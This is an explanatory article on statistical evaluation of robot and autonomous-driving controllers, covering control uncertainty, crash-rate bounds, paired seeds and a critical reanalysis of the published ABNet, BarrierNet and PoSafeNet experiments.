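*Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2026) studied chunking on real robot arms. At 15 commands per second, the arm tended to stop and start because each command was a distant target. At 60 per second, it could move continuously, but two of the three policies tested became much jerkier. Interpolating between slower commands didn't solve the problem because it magnified small prediction errors and couldn't restore the fine detail of the motion.

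One remedy uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it. The policy predicts the compressed form of a sequence, and the autoencoder turns it into commands. With a diffusion policy, jerk fell from 2.06 to 0.41 when peeling a cucumber, from 1.43 to 0.65 when wiping a vase and from 1.14 to 0.51 when writing on a board. Success rates stayed at 90% for peeling and 100% for the other two tasks.

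The joins between command sequences became worse when the robot computed the next sequence while still executing the current one, because the new sequence's first commands were out of date by the time it was ready. Switching to it could make the arm stall or even move backwards. The team therefore appends the usable part of the new sequence to recently executed commands and passes the result through the autoencoder to smooth the transition. This smoothing could also soften an urgent change of direction, so it needs its own test.

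Tests of any chunked controller should make an obstacle appear at random moments within a sequence. Suppose the car is again travelling at 20 m/s and needs 25 m to stop under full braking. If an obstacle appears 34 m ahead, the controller has 9 m, or 0.45 s, in which to react. A controller that uses new readings only every 0.8 s stops in time if the obstacle appears late in a sequence. If the obstacle appears just after a reading, the car travels 16 m before it starts to brake and hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s. The car would crash for about 44% of the possible moments, and a test in which the obstacle always appears at the same step could miss all of them.

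## How to report control uncertainty across repeated runs

Researchers usually support a claim of steadier commands with one figure for control uncertainty. They run the controller N times, save the command u_k(t) from each run k, and compute the standard deviation across the runs at each time:

s(t) = √( Σ (u_k(t) − ū(t))² / (N − 1) )

where ū(t) is the average command at that time. The figure is then the largest s(t) over the whole run. Xiao and colleagues use this calculation with 100 runs and give a separate figure for each command.

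In the lane test planned earlier, half of the runs start at the lane centre and half at 0.5 m, and the expert's readings have independent errors of 0.05 m. At the first step, the average command is 0 for the runs that start at the centre and −1 m/s for the others, so s(t) is 0.51 m/s. Two seconds later, every vehicle is near the centre and s(t) has settled at 0.11 m/s. The published figure would be 0.51 m/s, which would mostly reflect the choice of starting positions.

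### The largest value, the average and the band

The average of s(t) over all 400 steps of this test is 0.11 m/s, which describes ordinary driving much better. But an average can hide a short burst. For example, a controller whose s(t) is 0.05 m/s except for one second at 0.8 m/s averages only 0.07 m/s over a 40-second run. Compared with a controller that stays at 0.2 m/s throughout, it looks almost three times steadier by the average but four times less steady by the largest value. The largest value is the better warning if the burst happens beside an obstacle.

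Neither number shows when the commands spread out. A plot of the average command with a band of one or two standard deviations around it shows this in little space. But if half of the runs passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average command can point straight at it, as can happen when averaging several controllers. Drawing a dozen individual control profiles over the band makes such a split visible.

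### Runs that do not line up

All three summaries compare commands issued at the same time, but runs often reach the same place at different times. Suppose every vehicle gets the same 1 m/s swerve command for one second when it reaches a parked car. If half of the vehicles drive slightly slower and arrive a second later, then for two seconds half of the commands are 1 m/s and half are zero. s(t) is then 0.5 m/s, although the controller did the same thing at the same place in every run.

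Gentle driving has the same problem on a smaller scale. For a slow oscillation of ±0.5 m/s with a 10 s period, timing differences with a standard deviation of half a second produce an s(t) of up to 0.15 m/s. The tester can avoid this by comparing commands at the same distance along the road. The tester then needs to report the spread in arrival times separately, because otherwise a controller that hesitates unpredictably would look steady.

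Runs that end early cause a worse distortion. If 90 of 100 runs have commands with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s around zero, and the other ten steer steadily towards the wall at 1 m/s, s(t) starts at about 0.3 m/s. It falls to 0.1 m/s once the ten vehicles hit the wall and drop out, so the crashes make the later figures look better. Filling in the missing commands with zeros introduces a different error. It is safer to plot the number of active runs over time, and to compare two controllers only until the first run of either one ends.

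Vehicles that stop without crashing also need attention because they affect the spread across runs. One driving controller that Xiao and colleagues tested got past the obstacle in only 33% of its runs, so its spread combines cars that kept driving with cars that braked and stayed stopped.

### Why a small spread does not mean smooth commands

Control uncertainty and jitter can each occur without the other. This table extends the two earlier examples with what happens to the vehicles and a third set of runs that has both, all without pushes or sensor noise:

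| Commands | Control uncertainty (m/s) | Step-to-step change (m/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: +0.1 m/s in half of the runs, −0.1 m/s in the rest | 0.1 | 0 | Half of the vehicles hit the wall after 10 s |
| Alternating between +0.1 and −0.1 m/s, in step in all runs | 0 | 0.2 | Every vehicle stays within 1 cm of the centre |
| The same alternation, with half of the runs starting on −0.1 m/s | 0.1 | 0.2 | Every vehicle stays within 1 cm of the centre |

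The last two rows differ only in which command comes first. Starting every run with the same command would remove all the control uncertainty without making any ride smoother, so a claim about smoothness also needs a measure of jitter.

### Separating the scenario from the noise

Much of the spread between runs can be correct behaviour. A vehicle that starts 0.5 m off centre should get a different command from one that starts at the centre. A controller that ignored the vehicle's starting position would have a smaller control uncertainty but drive worse.

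If the effects of the scenario and the noise are independent, their variances add:

σ_total² = σ_scenario² + σ_noise²

One step into the lane test, the average commands of the two groups are 0 and −0.8 m/s, so the scenario part has a standard deviation of 0.4 m/s. Sensor noise and random pushes together contribute about 0.1 m/s, which makes the total √(0.4² + 0.1²) = 0.412 m/s. Halving the noise part lowers the total by only 2%, to 0.403 m/s. If we judged a method by the total standard deviation, as is usual, one that made the controller twice as steady under noise would seem to have almost no effect.

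A test with one run per scenario can't separate the two parts, so the tester has to repeat each scenario with several noise seeds. The variance between runs of the same scenario, averaged over the scenarios, estimates σ_noise². The variance between the scenario averages slightly overestimates σ_scenario² because each average still contains some noise, so the tester subtracts σ_noise²/R, where R is the number of runs per scenario. With 20 scenarios and five seeds each, the typical error is about 8% for the noise part and 16% for the scenario part. The total is still 100 runs, so separating the two parts requires no extra runs. Reporting the noise part for the worst scenario also helps, since an average over easy and hard scenarios can hide it.

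Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues used this design on real robots in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024). They ran two shirt-folding policies five times from each of five starting arrangements, and the policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs. Both succeeded every time from three arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. If the two policies had happened to start from different arrangements, either could have looked far better than the other.

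### How precise the figure is

A standard deviation estimated from N runs has a typical relative error of about 1/√(2(N − 1)) if the runs are independent and the commands at a given time are normally distributed.

| Runs | Typical error | 95% interval for a measured 0.20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 0.14 to 0.37 |
| 30 | 13% | 0.16 to 0.27 |
| 100 | 7% | 0.18 to 0.23 |
| 400 | 3.5% | 0.19 to 0.21 |

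Rare swerves increase the error. If one run in ten swerves at a given moment and the others do nothing, the typical error over 100 runs is about 13% instead of 7%.

The largest value over time is also biased upward. Suppose the true standard deviation is 0.20 m/s at each of 400 steps. Each measured s(t) is too high or too low by chance, and the largest is almost always too high. It averages about 0.24 m/s with 100 runs and about 0.35 m/s with ten. Longer runs and higher control rates increase the bias because they add more steps. The bias is smaller for a controller whose commands change slowly, because its neighbouring values of s(t) rise and fall together, so comparing controllers by their largest s(t) slightly favours smooth ones.

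One remedy is to choose the time in advance, such as when the vehicle reaches the obstacle. Another is to use half the runs to find when the spread is largest and the other half to measure the spread at that time.

#### Comparing two controllers

Xiao and colleagues report control uncertainties of 0.074 for one controller and 0.049 for another, from 100 runs each. The ratio is 0.66, a reduction of 34%. The logarithm of such a ratio has a standard error of about

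√(1/(2 × 99) + 1/(2 × 99)) = 0.10

so a rough 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.66·e^(−0.197) to 0.66·e^(0.197), or 0.54 to 0.81. The reduction could therefore be anywhere from 19% to 46%. This assumes independent runs, normally distributed commands and a time fixed in advance. The published figures are maxima over time, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

With about 50 runs per controller, there is an 80% chance that the interval for a reduction of this size will exclude zero. A 10% reduction needs about 700 runs per controller for the same chance.

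### What a clean safety record allows

If the true crash rate is p, the chance of no crashes in 100 independent runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This stays above 5% until p reaches about 3%, so 100 runs without a crash are still compatible with a true rate of about one crash in every 33 runs. To support a claim that the crash rate is below 1%, using the same 5% threshold, the tester needs 299 runs without a crash.

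Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, recommend reporting such bounds for robot policies instead of bare success rates. One robot poured ice into a sink in 38 of 50 runs, a success rate of 76%, but they claim only that its true rate is at least 64%, with 95% confidence. To compare two policies, they compute a 97.5% bound for each and call one better only if the bounds don't overlap. By the standard exact bounds, a controller with no crashes in 100 runs may have a crash rate as high as 3.6%, and a rival with three crashes may have a rate as low as 0.6%, so the comparison is undecided. The rival would need at least nine crashes for the bounds to separate. This rule is stricter than a direct test of the difference, but it also gives a bound on each controller's performance.

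Vincent and colleagues also bound the whole distribution of a continuous score, which is useful for reporting the smallest safety margin in each run. With 100 runs, we can be 95% confident that, for every margin at once, the true share of runs below it is at most about 12 percentage points above the observed share. If 5% of the runs came within 0.2 m of the wall, the true share could be as high as about 17%. For a single margin chosen in advance, the ordinary crash-rate calculation gives a tighter upper limit of about 10%.

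All of these bounds need independent runs under the conditions the claim covers. The checks in *MOVER*'s open-loop tests were not independent, because one predicted path could collide at several time points and neighbouring observations came from the same scene. One model collided 29 times and another 18 times among 15,357 checks. Even with independent checks, a difference this large would arise by chance 14% of the time, and the dependence makes the evidence for a real difference weaker still.

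### Shared seeds and bootstrap intervals

When two controllers face the same starts, pushes and sensor errors, part of the chance variation cancels. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, works this out for averages. If the two sets of results have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀ and a correlation ρ across n seeds, the difference between their averages has the variance

(σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀)/n

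With equal standard deviations and ρ = 0.9, runs with shared seeds compare two controllers as precisely as ten times as many runs with separate seeds. Sharma tested a basic income in a simulated economy with 22 shared seeds and estimated that it lowered an index of wealth inequality by 0.039, with a 95% interval for the change of −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the runs as unrelated gave an interval of −0.097 to +0.018, which would have left the direction of the change uncertain. Shared seeds are less precise than separate ones when the correlation is negative, but that seems unlikely for two controllers that face the same gusts.

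Running two controllers on the same seeds multiplies the standard error of the log ratio of their control uncertainties by √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between their commands and the commands are normally distributed. For example, lane controllers with gains of 2 and 4 that receive the same sensor errors, and no pushes, issue commands with a correlation of 0.98. With a hundred shared seeds, we could then estimate the ratio of their control uncertainties to within about 2%, instead of 10% with independent seeds.

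Not every simulator reproduces the same starting states from a fixed seed. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) uses fixed evaluation seeds in one driving simulator, but in another environment the seeds do not reproduce the starting states. A quick check is to run one controller twice with the same seed and see whether the two logs match exactly.

The bootstrap gives an interval without assuming a normal distribution. From 100 runs, the tester draws 100 at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the result. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The tester must draw whole runs, never single time steps, and must keep runs with a shared seed together. If each scenario has several noise seeds, the tester must draw whole scenarios. Li and colleagues took their 64 closed-loop scenarios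 from 54 recorded drives, so they also checked their intervals by drawing whole drives.

The bootstrap doesn't remove the bias in the largest value over time. Resampling adds new chance variation, and taking the largest value again in each resample tends to make the interval too high. The bootstrap works better for the time average or for the value at a time chosen in advance.

### Training the network again

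Running one trained network a thousand times doesn't show how the results would change if someone trained it again with the same method. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) therefore separates variation between runs of a fixed policy from variation between training runs. Li and colleagues state that their intervals cover only the choice of scenarios. *TrajWAM* (2026), a study of a driving model, averages the differences over two training seeds before resampling its 120 routes. The improvement was 6.05 points with one seed and 5.05 with the other, which is reassuring, but two seeds can't show how much a third might differ.

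Suppose a training method produces lane controllers whose gain averages 2, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between networks. The part of their control uncertainty that comes from sensor noise then varies by about 16% from one network to the next, and extra runs can't reduce that. If two methods both varied this much, the interval for the 34% reduction above, which was measured on one network per method, would run from a 59% reduction to a 7% increase. The comparison would need four or five networks per method.

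Measurements of the variation between runs differ a lot. *CLOVER* (2026) reports that three training runs of a driving planner differed by less than 0.02 points on NAVSIM, whose evaluation is deterministic. But NAVSIM scores single plans, so it may miss differences that would grow in closed loop.

In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) separated the sources of variance for agents that search for an object on a small grid. He trained two kinds of network with 30 seeds each, then replayed the saved networks three times with new random draws to divide the variance among the training seed, the map, the combination of the two, and evaluation noise. For the final success rate, about ten training seeds shared by both kinds of network were enough to detect a gap of 10 percentage points. For a yes-or-no verdict on whether a network had learned the task, 76% of the variance between seeds was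 evaluation noise, and detecting the same gap would have taken about a hundred seeds. Turning a continuous measurement into a pass or fail can greatly increase the number of seeds needed, which is a reason to report the smallest safety margin along with the crash count.

### Deciding when to stop

Adding runs until the result looks clear raises the chance of a false alarm. If two controllers are equally good and the tester checks for a difference at the 5% level after every 20 runs, up to 100, the chance of a false alarm at some point is about 14%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that allows repeated looks. The tester fixes the error rate and the maximum number of runs beforehand, and the method calculates which results justify stopping at each look.

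On real robots, the test detected a gap between 56% and 92% success after 19 to 23 runs per policy. It had not resolved two gaps of 8 and 9 percentage points after 100 runs each. In a simulated task, it took 225 runs per policy to distinguish a policy that never succeeded from one that succeeded in 3% of its runs. Crash rates of 0% and 3% would be about as hard to tell apart.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend the idea to any score between 0 and 1, including the smoothness of a path. The tester starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀) after each pair of runs. Here r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen from earlier runs only. If the new policy is no better, the evidence value doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. With ξ =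 1 and a steady advantage of 0.3, the value passes 20 after 12 pairs. Partial-credit scores cut the number of simulated runs by about 70% compared with a fixed-size test.

Control uncertainty doesn't fit this method directly because it is defined only for a set of runs. A tester could instead score each run by how much its commands differ from those of the noise-free run with the same start and pushes, capping and scaling that difference to lie between 0 and 1.

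### A reporting template

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend reporting collisions, partial progress and smoothness alongside the success rate. In their bowl-pushing task, one policy's smoothest and roughest runs both counted as successes. The template below lists safety first. Its right-hand column has the expected values for the lane test with the expert's rule.

| Item | Lane test |
|---|---|
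| Crashes, with 95% upper bound | 0 of 100 runs; at most 3% |
| Smallest safety margin in any run | 0.50 m |
| Runs that stopped or ended early | None |
| Scenarios, noise seeds per scenario, trained networks | 2 starts, 50 seeds each, one fixed rule |
| Input noise and control rate | Independent, 0.05 m; 10 commands per second |
| Control uncertainty from noise and pushes, after settling, with 95% interval | 0.11 m/s (0.10 to 0.13) |
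| The same without input noise | 0.03 m/s |
| Control uncertainty from the scenario | 0.50 m/s at the start, below 0.01 m/s after 2 s |
| Largest total value and when it occurs | 0.51 m/s at 0 s |
| Mean step-to-step change | 0.13 m/s |

A table comparing two controllers should have a column for each, the interval for their difference or ratio, and a note on whether both were run with the same seeds.

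## Reading a published result: the ABNet experiments

ABNet averages several controllers that each end in a safety layer. Xiao and colleagues report that this lowers control uncertainty and that ABNet never crashed in their driving tests, even with heavy image noise. The figures below come from their 2024 preprint. In the abstract of the peer-reviewed 2025 version, they describe a safety layer with an explicit formula, so the published results may differ and are worth checking before citing ABNet's performance.

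### What the network computes

*BarrierNet* (2021) introduced the safety layer on which ABNet builds. At every time step, the layer solves a small optimisation problem. For the lane vehicle and its wall at x = 1, it finds the command u that minimises

½Hu² + Fu, subject to u ≤ c(1 − x)

The rest of the network supplies H and F. Without the constraint, the network would output u = −F/H. With H = 1, F = −1 and c = 5, that would be 1 m/s towards the wall, as in the earlier example of this constraint. BarrierNet can learn c from data during training, so a designer does not have to tune it by hand. This is possible because software can calculate how the solution changes with H, F and c.

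ABNet runs several of these layers, called heads, side by side. Each head solves its own problem with its own H, F and c, and the network issues the weighted average

u = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w_h·u_h

The weights are zero or positive and sum to 1. Developers can train all the heads together, or train them separately and combine them afterwards. Xiao and colleagues compare separate training to a person learning one skill at a time.

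### Why the average keeps the guarantee

Suppose the lane vehicle has a margin of 0.2 m and two heads, with c = 3 and c = 5, which limit their speed commands towards the wall to 0.6 and 1.0 m/s. With equal weights, the average is at most 0.8 m/s, so it satisfies the barrier condition with c = 4. The same reasoning works for any number of heads, because each condition is linear in u, so we can multiply each one by its head's weight and add them up.

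An ordinary average of controllers has no such protection. If half of the networks steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the average can steer straight at it. In ABNet, a robot heading straight for the obstacle's centre can't increase its distance by steering at that moment, so every head has to brake in time, and their average does too. The robot may still end up stopped in front of the obstacle.

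When the commands are accelerations, the layer applies the barrier condition twice, first to b with a rate p and then to db/dt + p·b with a rate c. The proof requires all heads to share p. Suppose one head used 1 for both rates and another used 5 for both. Each would be safe alone, but their equal average only has to satisfy

b″ + 6b′ + 13b ≥ 0

where the primes are time derivatives. A vehicle that starts at rest 1 m from the wall and approaches as fast as this allows ends up 9 mm inside the wall after 1.6 s. If both heads use p = 1, with c = 1 and c = 5, the average satisfies the normal condition with rates 1 and 3, and the vehicle never reaches the wall.

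The proof also requires that the model of the vehicle's motion be accurate, that every head's problem have a solution, and that the condition hold between time steps as well as at them. Most importantly, the layer needs the true state. If ten heads all receive a margin of 0.5 m when the true margin is 0.2 m, they can all permit a dangerous speed, and averaging their outputs does not correct the error. Xiao and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation and note that the state is hard to estimate from images.

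### Ten heads, then a hundred

In the obstacle-avoidance test, a simulated robot drives around a circular obstacle to a goal, using two commands, a turning rate and an acceleration. In the second test, a two-link arm moves its tip past an obstacle, and the commands are the accelerations of its two joints. Xiao and colleagues trained the networks on 100 demonstrations for the robot and 1,000 for the arm. They then ran each network 100 times in closed loop, with uniform random noise of 10% of the input's magnitude.

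The ABNet paper doesn't state whether the safety layer also received the noisy state. If it received the true state, the theorem applies and the noise affects only the command that the network prefers. If it received the noisy state, any evidence of safety is purely experimental.

The table gives the largest control uncertainty during the run. The last column is the averaging formula's prediction for 100 heads, based on the results for one and ten.

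| Test and command | 1 head (BarrierNet) | 10 heads | 100 heads | 100 heads, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, first | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.046 |
| Obstacle, second | 0.047 | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.028 |
| Arm, first | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| Arm, second | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.007 |

If the heads' errors were independent, ten heads would have lowered the first figure from 0.074 to 0.023. It fell only to 0.049, which leaves 44% of the variance. Solving r + (1 − r)/10 = 0.44 gives a correlation r of about 0.38 between the heads' errors. At that correlation, another 90 heads should bring almost no improvement, and the published figure for 100 heads matches this prediction within sampling error.

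The other three rows do not fit the prediction. With 100 heads, the uncertainty in the robot's second command is 0.013, less than half the predicted value, and sampling error of about 7% is too small to explain the gap. A likely reason is that the 100-head network was trained separately, not made by adding 90 heads to the ten-head network, and it may have learned to respond less strongly to its inputs.

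Ten heads trained together also gave the robot's first command a lower uncertainty than ten trained separately, 0.049 compared with 0.065. The 95% interval for the ratio of the first figure to the second is 0.62 to 0.92, so chance variation in the runs is unlikely to explain the difference. There are results for only one network of each kind, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement comes from the number of heads and how much from differences between training runs.

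Xiao and colleagues call ABNet a "natural noise filter" when its heads have different observations, because each weight lies between 0 and 1. In both of these tests, all heads had the same input, so this argument can't explain the reductions.

### Steady commands and collisions

The obstacle test included several other controllers. The dropout average averages several passes through one network, each with different neurons switched off at random, and the deep ensemble averages separately trained networks. Neither has a safety layer. The controller with fixed barriers has one, but it can't learn the layer's parameters.

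| Controller | Testing error | Uncertainty, first and second command | Smallest margin in 100 runs | Each run's smallest margin, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.007 | 0.063, 0.049 | −14.1 | −3.0 ± 3.8 |
| Dropout average | 0.004 | 0.041, 0.026 | −2.1 | −1.3 ± 0.8 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.080 | 0.032, 0.020 | −35.1 | −3.2 ± 4.3 |
| Fixed barriers | 0.013 | 0.062, 0.052 | 36.7 | 47.8 ± 4.4 |
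| BarrierNet | 0.014 | 0.074, 0.047 | 5.0 | 8.0 ± 1.3 |
| ABNet, 10 heads | 0.008 | 0.049, 0.030 | 12.6 | 13.9 ± 1.3 |
| ABNet, 100 heads | 0.012 | 0.049, 0.013 | 10.1 | 11.7 ± 0.8 |

Ranking the controllers by lowest uncertainty in the first command would put the deep ensemble first, even though it has the worst safety margin. BarrierNet has the highest uncertainty in that command, but it never touched the obstacle.

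These margins are squared distances minus R², not clearances. A squared distance can't be negative, so a margin of −35.1 means the obstacle's radius is at least 5.9 in the simulation's units. BarrierNet's smallest margin of 5.0 therefore corresponds to a clearance of at most 0.4.

The last column measures how conservative a controller is. The formula in the preprint's appendix wrongly defines this as the largest value over the runs, while the caption of a later table correctly calls it the mean. For ten separately trained heads, the smallest value is 5.731 and the conservativeness is 6.269 ± 0.319. If 6.269 were the largest value, all 100 values would lie within 0.538 of each other, and their standard deviation could be at most about half of that, or 0.27. The published standard deviation, 0.319, is larger, so 6.269 has to be a mean.

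With means and standard deviations, we can also estimate how many runs went wrong, which the table doesn't show. If a set of values has a mean of −m and a standard deviation of s, the share at or above zero is at most

s²/(s² + m²)

This is Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution. For the dropout average, the controller with the lowest testing error, it gives a bound of 27%, so the robot hit the obstacle in at least 72 of the 100 runs.

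The smallest margin alone can give the opposite impression. On the arm, the dropout average had a smallest margin of −11.8, but its mean was 0.16 and its standard deviation was 2.1. With those figures, at most two runs could have been that bad. The worst case still matters for safety, but a reader also needs the number of collisions.

On the arm, the extra heads made the commands steadier but did not increase the safety margin. The smallest margin was 0.147 with BarrierNet, 0.039 with ten heads and 0.053 with 100. The arm avoided the obstacle in all three cases, and a smaller margin can mean a more efficient path.

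### Driving past a parked car

For the third test, Xiao and colleagues trained networks to imitate an optimisation program, using about 400,000 pairs of images and commands from the VISTA simulator. In each of the 100 runs, the car had to pass an obstacle that stood between 0.1 and 1.5 m to the left or right of its reference path. The team then repeated the test with random noise of 50% of the image values. Each cell in this table gives the result without the added noise, then the result with it.

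| Controller | Crashes | Runs that passed the obstacle | Uncertainty, first command | Uncertainty, second command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 6%, 31% | 94%, 69% | 0.443, 0.529 | 0.222, 0.239 |
| Deep ensemble | 9%, 27% | 91%, 73% | 0.431, 0.512 | 0.224, 0.225 |
| Fixed barriers | 4%, 1% | 39%, 37% | 0.513, 0.482 | 0.125, 0.127 |
| BarrierNet | 3%, 23% | 33%, 37% | 0.724, 0.730 | 0.385, 0.316 |
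| ABNet, 10 heads, same image | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% | 0.168, 0.151 | 0.316, 0.326 |
| ABNet, 10 heads, different image parts | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% | 0.172, 0.118 | 0.269, 0.213 |

When noise was added, BarrierNet's crashes rose from 3 to 23, but the uncertainty in its first command hardly changed and the uncertainty in its second fell, so control uncertainty did not predict the extra crashes. Without added noise, the car neither passed the obstacle nor crashed in 64 runs, mostly because it braked and stayed in front of it. With noise, the number of such runs fell to 40. Most of this drop seems to come from the car crashing in runs where it would otherwise have stopped.

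BarrierNet has a tick in the preprint's column for theoretical guarantees. But without added noise, its smallest margin in each run averaged −4.9, with a standard deviation of 4.8, so by Cantelli's inequality at least half of its runs violated the barrier. Because the barrier includes some extra space around the obstacle, a violation isn't always a crash. The tick means only that a theorem exists, and the theorem's conditions may not have held in the test. Xiao and colleagues attribute the crashes to badly learned barrier parameters, which made violations between time steps worse. An inaccurate estimate of the state from the images could have had the same effect.

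Averaging alone poorly explains why ABNet did so much better. The preprint also reports results for a method that merges several BarrierNet policies with a statistical weighting and has no safety proof. That method crashed in 2% of runs without noise and 24% with it, almost the same as a single BarrierNet. ABNet's heads were trained together, and the network learned to steer around the obstacle instead of stopping, which may be the more important difference.

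### Which differences 100 runs can support

Zero crashes in one 100-run test of ABNet is compatible with a crash rate of up to 3%. Three versions, the two in the table and one with 20 heads, completed both tests without a crash, for a total of 600 runs. This limits the average crash rate across those six sets of runs to 0.5%, but it doesn't show how another trained network would do.

Without added noise, the difference between ABNet's 0 crashes and BarrierNet's 3 is too small to support a conclusion. If both had the same crash rate, a gap at least this large would arise about 25% of the time by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two counts. The same probability is 3% for the plain network's 6 crashes and 0.3% for the deep ensemble's 9. These probabilities aren't corrected for the number of comparisons in the table, so the result for the plain network is borderline.

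With noisy inputs, BarrierNet crashed in 23 of 100 runs and ABNet in none, which is strong evidence that ABNet crashes less often. If both had the same crash rate, a gap this large would arise less than once in a million pairs of tests. BarrierNet's increase from 3 crashes without noise to 23 with it would arise by chance less than once in ten thousand. But 100 runs are too few to show whether ABNet crashes less often than the controller with fixed barriers, which crashed once. Those two did drive differently, since ABNet passed the obstacle in every run and the other controller in only 37.

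The drop in the first command's uncertainty from 0.724 to 0.168 is far larger than sampling error would explain. In the second command, ABNet has little or no advantage over BarrierNet. Without noise, the ratio of 0.316 to 0.385 has a 95% interval from 0.67 to 1.00, and with noise ABNet's figure is slightly higher. The plain network was steadier in that command than the ten-head ABNet with shared images, but it still crashed in nearly a third of the noisy runs.

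### What the spread in the driving test measures

Much of the spread in these results probably comes from the obstacle's random position, because a good controller has to steer left in some runs and right in others. Noise can't explain all of it, since the spread was already there in the first driving test, where Xiao and colleagues added no noise.

We can try to subtract the first test's variance from the second's to isolate the noise. For BarrierNet's first command this gives

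√(0.730² − 0.724²) = 0.09

but with sampling error the true value could be anything from zero to about 0.5. For ABNet's first command the subtraction gives a negative variance, because its spread was smaller with noise than without. The version with different image parts shows the biggest drop, from 0.172 to 0.118, and the standard deviation of its smallest margin fell from 1.4 to 0.4. Perhaps the noisy images made the network respond less to the obstacle's exact position, or perhaps the two tests drew different obstacles. Several noise seeds for each obstacle position would have answered this.

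It isn't clear which command is which, because the preprint's main text labels the first command steering and the second acceleration, while the caption of the table with noisy images reverses them. The caption seems more plausible. BarrierNet braked in many runs and drove past in others, which would spread out its acceleration, and it has by far the larger figure for the first command. If the caption is right, the drop from 0.724 to 0.168 mainly shows that ABNet didn't stop for the obstacle.

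The preprint also claims that control becomes smoother with more heads. Its evidence is a set of plots in which ABNet's control profiles look smoother than BarrierNet's. According to the captions, the controls "are subject to input noise, and thus are non-smooth", as expected when a controller with some gain receives noisy readings. But the tables contain no measure of jitter, and control uncertainty is not a substitute. The mean step-to-step change in control over the same 100 runs would have been enough to test the claim.

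### The 2026 follow-up

Wong, Xiao and Rus (2026), two of whom had also worked on ABNet, retested BarrierNet and ABNet in *PoSafeNet* on harder tasks with several safety constraints, which can conflict. For example, if avoiding an obstacle requires a command of at least 1 m/s to the left but the lane edge allows at most 0.5 m/s, no command satisfies both constraints. The optimisation in each head then has no solution, so there are no outputs to average.

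With three obstacles instead of one, ABNet's optimisation found solutions throughout only 35% of runs, and BarrierNet's throughout 44%. ABNet had five heads, and its runs took about five times as long to compute. Its smallest margin was −61. Adding a slack variable, which lets the layer break a constraint for a penalty, raised BarrierNet's rate to 83%, but Wong and colleagues could not get ABNet to train with one. (In their footnote, they attribute the failure to the version without slack, but the table contains results for that version.) ABNet's explicit formula doesn't solve this problem, since they report that it works for at most two constraints.

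PoSafeNet handles conflicts by ranking the constraints. It adjusts the network's original command just enough to satisfy each constraint in turn, ending with the most important. This always produces a command, but a later adjustment can undo an earlier one, so a car may leave its lane to avoid a collision.

In VISTA, the team placed two obstacles on the road and added limits at the lane edges. These are some of their results over 100 runs each:

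| Controller | Crashes | Uncertainty, first command | Uncertainty, second command |
|---|---|---|---|
| BarrierNet, with lane limits | 100% | 0.038 | 0.406 |
| ABNet, with lane limits | 75% | 0.099 | 0.651 |
| PoSafeNet, lane limits ranked above obstacles | 59% | 0.108 | 0.742 |
| Plain network | 85% | 0.134 | 0.413 |
| PoSafeNet, obstacles ranked first, average of heads | 0% | 0.287 | 0.387 |
| BarrierNet, without lane limits | 0% | 0.384 | 0.558 |
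| ABNet, without lane limits | 0% | 0.401 | 0.423 |

All four controllers with an uncertainty below 0.14 in the first command crashed in more than half of their runs, and none of the others crashed. This also holds for the four controllers that the table leaves out. A car that has to pass obstacles on random sides needs to vary its commands between runs, and one that issues nearly the same commands every time will hit many of the obstacles.

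These uncertainties aren't comparable with the 2024 figures, because Wong and colleagues averaged the standard deviation over time instead of taking its largest value. They also describe the noise in the obstacle test inconsistently. They call it observation noise in the main text, but in the appendix they give its size as 10% of the "control input scale", which could mean they added it to the commands. They also repeat the earlier confusion about labels in their driving model. The first command changes the speed in the equations, but they list the steering rate first in the text.

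PoSafeNet's safety claim is narrower than readers might infer from the table. Its proof assumes that constraints of equal rank don't conflict, and Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the driving task may break this assumption. PoSafeNet's clean record on that task is therefore an experimental result. The averaged version also spent 20% of its time outside the lane, and a version that selects a single head spent 37%.
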